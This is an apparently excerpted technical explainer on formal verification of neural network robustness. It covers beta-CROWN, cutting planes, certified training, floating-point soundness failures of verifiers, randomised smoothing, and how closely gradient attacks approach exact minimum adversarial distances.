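Splitting neurons produces at most 2^n cases for n unstable neurons. Once every neuron has a fixed state, a method that enforces all the split constraints finds the exact minimum. Splitting the input region tightens the bounds as the boxes shrink, and eventually produces a proof or a counterexample unless the lowest margin is exactly zero. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers split the input region for problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, and usually split neurons for images.

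The choice of which neuron to split affects how many cases the verifier has to examine. A rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for them and picks the best.

### Carrying split constraints into the bound with beta-CROWN

Plain CROWN can replace a split neuron with the exact line h = z or h = 0, but it still minimises over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that don't belong to the case. Wang and colleagues solved this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron:

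- If the split says z ≥ 0, subtract β·z from the margin's lower bound.
- If it says z ≤ 0, add β·z.

This term can only lower the bound for inputs that satisfy the constraint, so the result remains valid. It raises the bound for inputs that violate the constraint, so those inputs no longer lower the minimum.

Return to the margin 1 + 0.3·h1 − 1.5·h2 at epsilon 0.75, and split on h1 instead of tuning its slope. When h1 is off, the bound is 0.25. When h1 is on, h1 equals z1 and CROWN's linear bound is 0.775 + 0.55·(x1 + x2). Its minimum is −0.05, at (−0.75, −0.75), but h1 is off at that point. Subtracting β·z1 turns the minimum into

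0.775 − 0.5·β − 1.5·|0.55 − β|

This is −0.05 at β = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at β = 0.55. Beta-CROWN finds such values of β by gradient ascent, usually adjusting the slopes α at the same time. Wang and colleagues prove that, for given intermediate bounds, the best α and β give the same result as a linear program over the triangles with all the split constraints.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. In the original two-neuron network, h1 and h2 are never on together. At epsilon 1, CROWN's bound for that combination is still −0.05, and no neuron is left to split. With multipliers β1 = 1.2 + β2 for h1 and β2 for h2, the bound becomes 1.75 + 0.5·β2, which grows without limit as β2 increases. This can happen only if no input satisfies both constraints, so the verifier can discard the case. Plain CROWN would need a linear program to detect this, so splitting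 is complete with beta-CROWN but not with CROWN alone.

### What graphics processors changed

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can do quickly in large batches, so a verifier can bound thousands of cases at once. The simplex method for linear programs is hard to speed up this way because it takes a long sequence of steps that depend on one another.

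Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Verifier | How it bounds each case | Mean time | Mean number of cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | Linear programs | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 seconds | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | Bound propagation with split constraints | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |
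| Beta-CROWN, FSB splitting rule | Bound propagation with split constraints | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |

The linear programs took about 2.3 seconds per case, and beta-CROWN with the same splitting rule took about 0.4 milliseconds. The results for BaBSR and Fast-and-Complete come from their own papers, so differences in hardware account for some of the gap.

Splitting lets a verifier prove much more. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial inputs, at epsilon 0.3, CROWN alone certified 1% of 200 test images, in 0.1 seconds each. Beta-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5%, in about 21 seconds each. PGD showed that the robust accuracy was at most 76.5%. A verifier based on semidefinite programs, which are tighter than the triangle relaxation, certified only 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. The gap between beta-CROWN's certified accuracy and PGD's upper bound can be larger than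 it was here. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, beta-CROWN certified 46.5% of images, while 65% were still classified correctly under PGD.

### Cutting planes, learned clauses and clipping

The triangle relaxes each neuron separately. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that links several neurons and holds for every real input, but excludes some combinations that the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron network at epsilon 0.75, h1 is at most 2, h2 is at most 0.5, and at least one of them is always zero. Therefore

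h1/2 + h2/0.5 ≤ 1

Adding this constraint to the interval bounds rules out h1 = 2 together with h2 = 0.5. The worst remaining combination is h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, so the bound rises from −0.35 to 0.25 without splitting.

Real networks have too many possible cuts to include them all. GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already ruled out. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a competition benchmark of 30 image problems, at most 29 of which were provable. Beta-CROWN proved 20 problems in an average of 29 seconds each, and BICCOS proved 25 in an average of 32 seconds each.

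NeuralSAT also reuses information from failed cases, but stores it as logical clauses. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logic formulas. When a combination of neuron states is impossible, the solver identifies which splits caused the conflict and records a clause that forbids that combination. In the two-neuron network, it could record "h1 is off or h2 is off", and then immediately set h2 to off in any case where h1 is on. In a large network, one short clause can rule out many cases that the verifier hasn't reached yet.

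Clip-and-Verify tightens the intermediate bounds. Beta-CROWN can recompute l and u for every hidden neuron after each split, but this takes so long that existing implementations compute them once and keep them. In the example with the changed margin, the case with h1 on had a lower bound of 0.5, although the true minimum is 1. The bound was loose because the upper line for h2 still used the old range for z2, from −2.5 to 0.5, even though h2 is always off when h1 is on.

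Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to update the bounds without a full new pass:

- **Complete clipping** recomputes a neuron's bounds subject to the split constraints. In the example, it lowers the upper bound of z2 to −0.5, which switches h2 off and raises the margin's bound to 1.
- **Relaxed clipping** shrinks the input region to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying a constraint, and then reuses the stored linear bounds on that box. If h2 is on, x1 + x2 is at most −1, so neither input can exceed −0.25. The new box is a ninth of the original square, and h1 is off throughout it. For the case with h1 on, the smallest box is the whole square, so relaxed clipping gains nothing.

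When a verifier splits the input region, clipping can also use the linear bound on the margin. Wherever that bound is positive, the property holds, so the verifier can discard those inputs and continue with the rest.

The effect on running time varies. The table gives total numbers of cases, and total times for the problems each method proved.

| Problems | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
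|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 seconds | 2.6 million, 150 seconds | 1.5 million, 169 seconds |
| Stability of a drone controller | 142 million cases, 115 seconds | 66 million, 98 seconds | 5.3 million, 84 seconds |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 seconds | 2.3 million, 1,166 seconds | 2.1 million, 2,846 seconds |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it added work to each one. On the database and streaming networks, this extra work made it 80% slower than no clipping. On the drone problems, it removed 96% of the cases and cut the running time by 27%. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that includes these methods, had told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping could cut running time on stability problems by over half.

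The savings were larger on harder problems. In one drone-control task, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version of the task with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days.

Clipping also works well with cuts from BICCOS, and together they proved 27 of the 30 image problems. On the CIFAR-10 network where beta-CROWN had left a large gap, the combination certified 51.5% of images, still well below the 65% that survived PGD.

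### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The simplest version computes interval bounds on the class scores over the perturbation set of each training image. It then minimises the cross-entropy loss on the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others.

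Tighter bounds lower the loss, so training favours smaller weights and neurons that stay on or off throughout the perturbation set. In the original two-neuron network at epsilon 0.75, changing the constant in h2 from −1 to −1.5 would keep that neuron off everywhere in the square, and interval bounds alone would then give a margin of at least 0.4. Training on a verifier's bounds also made one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks much faster to verify than its PGD-trained counterpart.

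This training tends to reduce accuracy on unmodified images. A network with few unstable neurons is nearly linear around each image, which makes complicated class boundaries harder to fit. Interval bounds also combine values that never occur together, such as h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5, so training penalises the network for errors it cannot make. MTL-IBP, a newer method, mixes the interval loss with the loss on adversarial inputs. Giving the interval loss less weight can preserve more accuracy but makes the network harder to verify.

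Konstantin Kaulen trained the six convolutional networks in his competition benchmark with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
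| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the standard certified network has an ordinary accuracy of only 57.19%, compared with 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. The architectures differ, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Certified training has still improved a great deal since Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had a certified accuracy of 22.40% at this epsilon.

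Of the 60,000 verification tasks, 2,994 timed out. Those tasks alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another. The time-outs also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, for example, the results don't show whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but more of its images are undecided. If all of those images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network.

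Hard problems usually require splitting, even for these networks. The benchmark's 60 problems range from some that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds to some that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 27 and NeuralSAT for 16. SuperSimple, a tool that uses CROWN and alpha-CROWN but never splits, proved none.

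## What a guarantee covers and where verifiers have been wrong

A proof of robustness covers one network, one input and one perturbation set. In the two-neuron network, a verifier can prove that the square around (0, 0) with epsilon 0.8 contains no adversarial input. That proof doesn't apply at epsilon 0.9, where adversarial inputs exist, or to squares around other points. Retraining or quantising the network changes its weights, so the new network needs a new proof. Certified accuracy covers only the test images the verifier checked. For other images it is a statistical estimate, like ordinary accuracy.

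Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic. A real network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of nearly every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic too, so rounding can affect both the network and the proof. Verifiers can also have bugs.

### Rounding errors near a margin of zero

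Rounding matters most when the lowest margin is close to zero. In the two-neuron network at epsilon 0.833333333, just under the robust radius of 5/6, the lowest margin is 1 − 0.999999999, or one billionth. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.999999999 to 1, so the network can compute a margin of zero or less at a point where the exact margin is positive.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately constructed such cases for MIPVerify, the complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They trained an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network on PGD inputs and took 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify had proved robust. For each image, they followed three steps:

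1. Darken the image until it is barely robust. A binary search looks for a brightness at which MIPVerify proves robustness, although it no longer does so when the brightness factor is lower by less than 10^−7.
2. Find nearly the worst input in the perturbation set. Another binary search raises the margin that MIPVerify must prove until the proof just fails, and MIPVerify then returns the input that caused the failure.
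3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^−7 to small patches of that input, run the real network, and keep the changes that lower the computed margin.

The last step works because such tiny changes make the network's scores jump irregularly. In the example that Jia and Rinard plotted, no ReLU switched on or off, so rounding alone caused the jumps.

They attacked five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to an adversarial input that MIPVerify had ruled out.

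| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| Default method, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd algorithm, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

In total, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It did best against the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the other methods but makes larger rounding errors. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify timed out before the search got close enough to a margin of zero.

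The darkened images were made to be barely robust, and few natural images are likely to be so close to the limit. The results are therefore not evidence that the certified accuracy of either network is far off. But an attacker who can submit any image can look for one of these exceptions.

Loose bounds accidentally give incomplete verifiers some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard still defeated it by designing the network themselves. They set the bias of one neuron so that, in exact arithmetic, the neuron never quite switches on. The neuron's output is the score of one class, and the other class has a fixed score of 10^−7, so the second class should always win. CROWN proved that it would, but rounding errors in the running network pushed the neuron's output above 10^−7. The attack worked with all five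 convolution methods.

An attacker can also add layers that multiply both scores by 10 million, so that rounding errors look like ordinary scores. For this reason, Jia and Rinard warn against trying to fix the problem by verifying at epsilon 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because such a small allowance is not guaranteed to be large enough.

One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, with enough allowance for the network's own rounding. The allowance depends on how the network is computed, so switching to the Winograd algorithm could invalidate the proof. Another remedy is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the resulting output steps are more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest step removes the error.

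### The same network on different machines

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can be wrong about a deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the scores that the network would produce in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every score that the network can produce on the machine where it runs.

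The difference arises because floating-point sums depend on precision and order. In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0 because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53 gives 512, but adding 2^53 before the ones gives 0 because each 1 is rounded away. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, so their order can differ from that of an ordinary processor.

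Szász and colleagues used such sums as hidden switches in an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. When the sum gives the result the attacker chose, the network changes its labels and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one version had 0.11% accuracy when it classified images one at a time, but 98.11% in batches of ten.

They tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, beta-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, in ten configurations. A verifier failed if it certified any of the first 100 test images as robust.

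| Switch | Where it changed the labels | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | None of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The hardest switch is the sum of 512 ones. A verifier that adds from left to right never rounds, so its lower and upper bounds are both exactly 512. These bounds are correct for the exact sum but exclude the 0 that adding in a different order produces. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder switch to luck, such as unusually wide bounds.

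These switches need an attacker who controls the weights and knows something about the machine. None of the tested environments triggered the hardest switch, so missing it may not have been a practical failure. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a practically sound verifier should allow for all of them. They suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

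It would be easier to fix the order and precision of arithmetic operations on the deployed machine and have the verifier match them exactly. Bound propagation would then be practically sound, but Szász and colleagues don't provide such a verifier. PyRAT's developers claim it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but Szász and colleagues did not test it.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

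In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting outputs that missed a violation by up to 10^−6. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more proofs counted as wrong. The verifier NNV went from no incorrect results to 19 and dropped from fifth place to sixth.

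A tolerance can also make two contradictory answers count as correct. At epsilon 0.83332, the lowest margin in the two-neuron network is 0.00004, so a proof of robustness is correct. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the corner (−0.83332, −0.83332) would also pass as a counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a compromise in which the counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the resulting scores violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty. If the scores fall short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but other tools' proofs stand. In the example, both tools would get full points.

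The reference run also rounds its results. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary might pass or fail depending on the software. Standardising the software makes the result reproducible, but another machine could still give a different answer.

### Planted counterexamples and software bugs

False proofs are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

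The competition also accepts reports from SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and optimisation. It reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", yet they earn points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

One way to catch verifier errors is to build test problems with known answers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark translates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas into networks, much like the construction used to show that verification is NP-hard. If a verifier claims to prove robustness for a network built from a satisfiable formula, the proof must be wrong.

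For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with planted counterexamples. For each network, they generated ten random inputs and chose a point near the edge of each input's perturbation set as the counterexample. They also included ten ordinary inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every proof was false.

The training had two conflicting goals. One part of the loss made the network misclassify the planted points, but it had no further effect once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the errors easier to find. The other part trained the network to resist PGD everywhere else. Training only on the latest PGD inputs kept undoing earlier progress, so Zhou and colleagues reused the PGD inputs from the last 300 passes through the data.

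They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. Most are probably in very small pockets of misclassified inputs. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified point was less than 0.001, while epsilon was 0.5 on one and 0.2 on the other.

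The table shows how many hidden counterexamples each verifier missed while reporting a proof. It includes only the networks where this happened. Each verifier had 100 seconds per problem.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Two with average pooling | 7 of 10 |
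| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Two with average pooling | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None | 0 |
| PyRAT | None | 0 |

An average pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by its full width. The window moves differently in the benchmark's networks, so the library computed wrong bounds, without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct result than agreement between verifiers that share no code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown,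 but its developers suspect a problem in how it uses the optimiser Gurobi.

Passing SoundnessBench is only weak evidence of soundness, because a verifier that always times out would also pass. On the networks with two convolutional layers, for example, PyRAT proved 12.5% of the ordinary problems, compared with 32.5% for α,β-CROWN.

ACT, another tool for testing verifiers, runs sample inputs through the network and checks the results against the verifier's bounds, which could reveal an error like the one in auto_LiRPA. DeepGalaxy, by Xie and Zhang, mutates networks and properties and looks for disagreements between verifiers. DelBugV, by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks a network that triggers a verifier bug to a smaller one that still triggers it, which makes the cause easier to find.

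### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are too large and too heavily optimised for anyone to prove them correct, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Marabou can produce proofs that a much simpler program checks, so users have to trust only the checker.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this feature to Marabou. Each branch of the proof ends in a set of linear equations that has no solution within the variables' bounds. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) gives the condition for showing this, which is a form of Farkas's lemma. Write the equations as A·V = 0, with every variable in V between a lower and an upper bound. A list of weights w proves that there is no solution if

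w·A·V < 0 for every V within the bounds

because a solution would make the left side zero. The checker only has to combine the equations using these weights and find the largest value that the bounds allow.

In the two-neuron network, adding the equations for z1 and z2 with equal weights gives z1 + z2 = −0.5, which is a complete proof that the two neurons can't both be on. At epsilon 0.75, similar combinations prove the margin bounds of 0.4 with h2 off and 0.25 with only h2 on.

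Bounds that follow from the ReLU itself need an extra rule, because the ReLU isn't linear. For example, if weights prove that h is at most 5, it follows from the rule that z is at most 5 too. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such steps as lemmas, each with its own weights.

Isac and colleagues describe the extra running time as minimal, but storage can be a bigger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and may need a lot of memory even for a small network.

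Some of Marabou's recorded proofs were wrong even though its conclusions were right, so the checker can reject a correct result. The proofs also leave out preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before Marabou starts recording the proof. An error in that step could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem.

Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in a language that also supports mathematical proofs about programs. Its developers proved that the core of the checker is sound. In their tests, both checkers accepted every proof. But even a perfect checker only confirms a statement about exact arithmetic, so it would not detect the switches that Szász and colleagues built.

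Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also worked on NeuralSAT, followed with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). The competition organisers hope to eventually require a checkable proof for every claim that a property holds.

### Guarantees with a small chance of error

Randomised smoothing replaces the network with a new classifier that is easier to certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input. The new classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of that input.

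Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

The formula assumes the worst decision boundary, a flat one at right angles to the attacker's change. The two-neuron network has nearly this boundary. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of the centre get the correct label with probability 0.9908. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9908) is about 2.36, R is about 0.5 × 2.36 = 1.18. The original network's nearest error is also about 1.18 from the centre.

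For a real network, nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 3.81σ. A million copies would raise R only to 4.35σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Smoothing needs only the labels the network predicts, so it works on networks far too large for complete verifiers. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. That radius allows one colour value to change by half its range, but if all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel image change equally, each can change by only a third of one brightness step.

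The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. If the network misclassifies only a tiny region near the input, noisy copies of the input almost never land there, so the smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius even though the network has an adversarial input close by. To benefit from the guarantee, a user has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

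NNV and its successor n2v offer another probabilistic method, based on conformal prediction. NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods do. The method compares a new random input with earlier ones. Suppose we draw 999 inputs at random from the perturbation set and record the lowest margin. If we draw one more in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the new input's margin is below the earlier minimum is at most 1 in 1,000.

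This limits how often random inputs cause errors, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. At epsilon 1, the two-neuron network has about an even chance of classifying all of 50 random inputs correctly. The method would then give at most a 1 in 51 chance that the next random input has a lower margin than all 50, but the corner (−1, −1) would still be adversarial.

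## How close attacks come to the exact answer

On a small network, a complete verifier can find the distance to the nearest adversarial input, so we can measure how far an attack overshoots it. AttackBench cannot measure this because it compares attacks only with one another. In the two-neuron network, DeepFool and C&W overshoot by 70%. The average overshoot is much smaller on trained networks, but it can still be large for individual inputs.

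### C&W against Reluplex

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, and a copy trained on adversarial inputs by Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they searched for the closest input that the network would give that label, which made 90 searches per network and distance measure. Each search started from an adversarial input found with C&W. Reluplex then ran a binary search on the distance, each time either finding a closer input with the same wrong label or proving that none existed within the distance tested. The search stopped when the minimum distance was known to within 0.001.

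Reluplex had handled only the L-infinity distance. Extending it to L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, involved writing each absolute value as |x| = max(0, 2x) − x. This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and the L1 searches typically took longer than the L-infinity ones.

The table covers only the searches that finished. The last column is the average of the improvements from the individual searches, so it differs from the ratio of the two average distances.

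| Network | Distance | Finished, of 90 | C&W, average | Exact, average | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six searches are too few to support any conclusion about the ordinary network under L1.

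When Reluplex timed out, Carlini and colleagues recorded the closest adversarial input it had found by then, though the paper doesn't give the time limit. Across all 90 searches on the ordinary network under L-infinity, the average improvement over C&W drops to 6.0%. The drop comes from the 52 searches that timed out, which had improved on C&W by an average of 1.9%. Because those searches were unfinished, the lower average doesn't show that C&W comes closer to the exact answer. C&W's distance in them averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the 0.042 in the searches that finished, so the exact answers for this network come mostly from inputs with an adversarial input close by.

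In many individual cases, the exact minimum was 30% or 40% below C&W's distance. Large gaps tended to occur together. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, Reluplex improved on C&W's distance by 21% to 47%, depending on the target label. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial input and ended in a worse local minimum. It reached the nearest one if the search started with a small step in the right direction, but random first steps helped little.

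Carlini and colleagues interpret their results as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks find nearly the worst possible inputs. The averages support the conjecture, but tests on just ten images produced several clear exceptions.

The exact distances also show how far adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial input, which attacks can only estimate. On the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can find a closer adversarial input for those images and labels. In seven of the 35 cases, however, training brought the nearest adversarial input closer, by an average of 12.8%.

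### Adversarial inputs that PGD misses

For attacks with a fixed epsilon, the comparable measure is the share of vulnerable inputs on which the attack fails. An input is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but an adversarial input exists within epsilon of it. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on the same test sets. The table shows the five MNIST networks for which the verifier reached a definite answer on all 10,000 images.

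| Network | Epsilon | Vulnerable images | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, trained on PGD inputs | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

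With the Gurobi solver, the verifier found an adversarial input for every image on which PGD had found one. With the open-source solver GLPK, it missed some. On the second network in the table, PGD showed that 4.11% of all images were misclassified or vulnerable, while the verifier with GLPK showed this for only 3.50% because it timed out on almost 4% of the images.

PGD nearly always succeeded when an image's nearest adversarial input was close to it, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached epsilon, the limit on perturbation size. Tjeng and colleagues measured this by grouping the vulnerable images by exact minimum distance and running PGD once on each, from a random start. Their explanation is that a run succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an error, and such points take up less of the perturbation set when the error is near the set's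 edge.

The two-neuron network behaves the same way. A single PGD run from a random start succeeds 8% of the time when epsilon is barely above 5/6, 12.5% at epsilon 1, and 87.5% at epsilon 1.5, where following the misleading slope also leads to an error.

More restarts would probably have found some of the missing inputs. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network so that as many adversarial inputs as possible lie just inside epsilon. The network would then look robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't.

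Incomplete verifiers can be further from the exact answer than attacks are. Tjeng and colleagues compared the radii that several incomplete verifiers proved with the exact minimum on 100 images, using small MNIST networks without robust training. Under L-infinity, the best proven radius was less than half the true one.

### Seven attacks against MIPVerify

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison of distances. They trained nine networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining three architectures with three training methods: ordinary training, training on PGD inputs, and training on PGD inputs while also keeping neurons stable and removing weights. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and at most two hidden layers. None of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of the images correctly.

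On about 2,250 images per dataset, the researchers ran FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W, uniform random noise and the Brendel & Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary from an input that is already misclassified. For the attacks that need a fixed epsilon, they searched for the smallest one that worked. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial input that any attack found and used its distance as MIPVerify's starting bound. MIPVerify had 120 seconds for a first run and up to 7,200 seconds for a second.

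The pool's L-infinity distance exceeded the exact distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The error was less than one brightness step (1/255) for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. It varied between networks. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the distance was 8.76% too long, and fewer than half the images were within one brightness step.

More computation did not always help. With settings that required less computation, the overshoot was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, and those attacks took about eight hours on a single desktop computer. The main experiment, with the stronger attacks and MIPVerify, took about 45,000 processor-core hours, including test runs.

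The attack distances were also almost proportional to the exact ones. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line relating the two, and its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A predictable error is easy to correct. If an attack always overshot by 10%, dividing its distances by 1.1 would make them exact. Even the distances found with random noise on CIFAR-10, which were about 13 times too long, were fairly predictable, with an R² of 0.91.

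They also fitted a cautious line, chosen so that the true distance should fall below it for only 1% of inputs. On images left out of the fitting, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 tests, and 4.1% in the other. The line gives a useful estimate, but fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, so it can't replace the verifier on networks where the verifier doesn't work.

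To see which attacks mattered, Marro and Lombardi tried every smaller pool and kept the one with the highest R² for each size:

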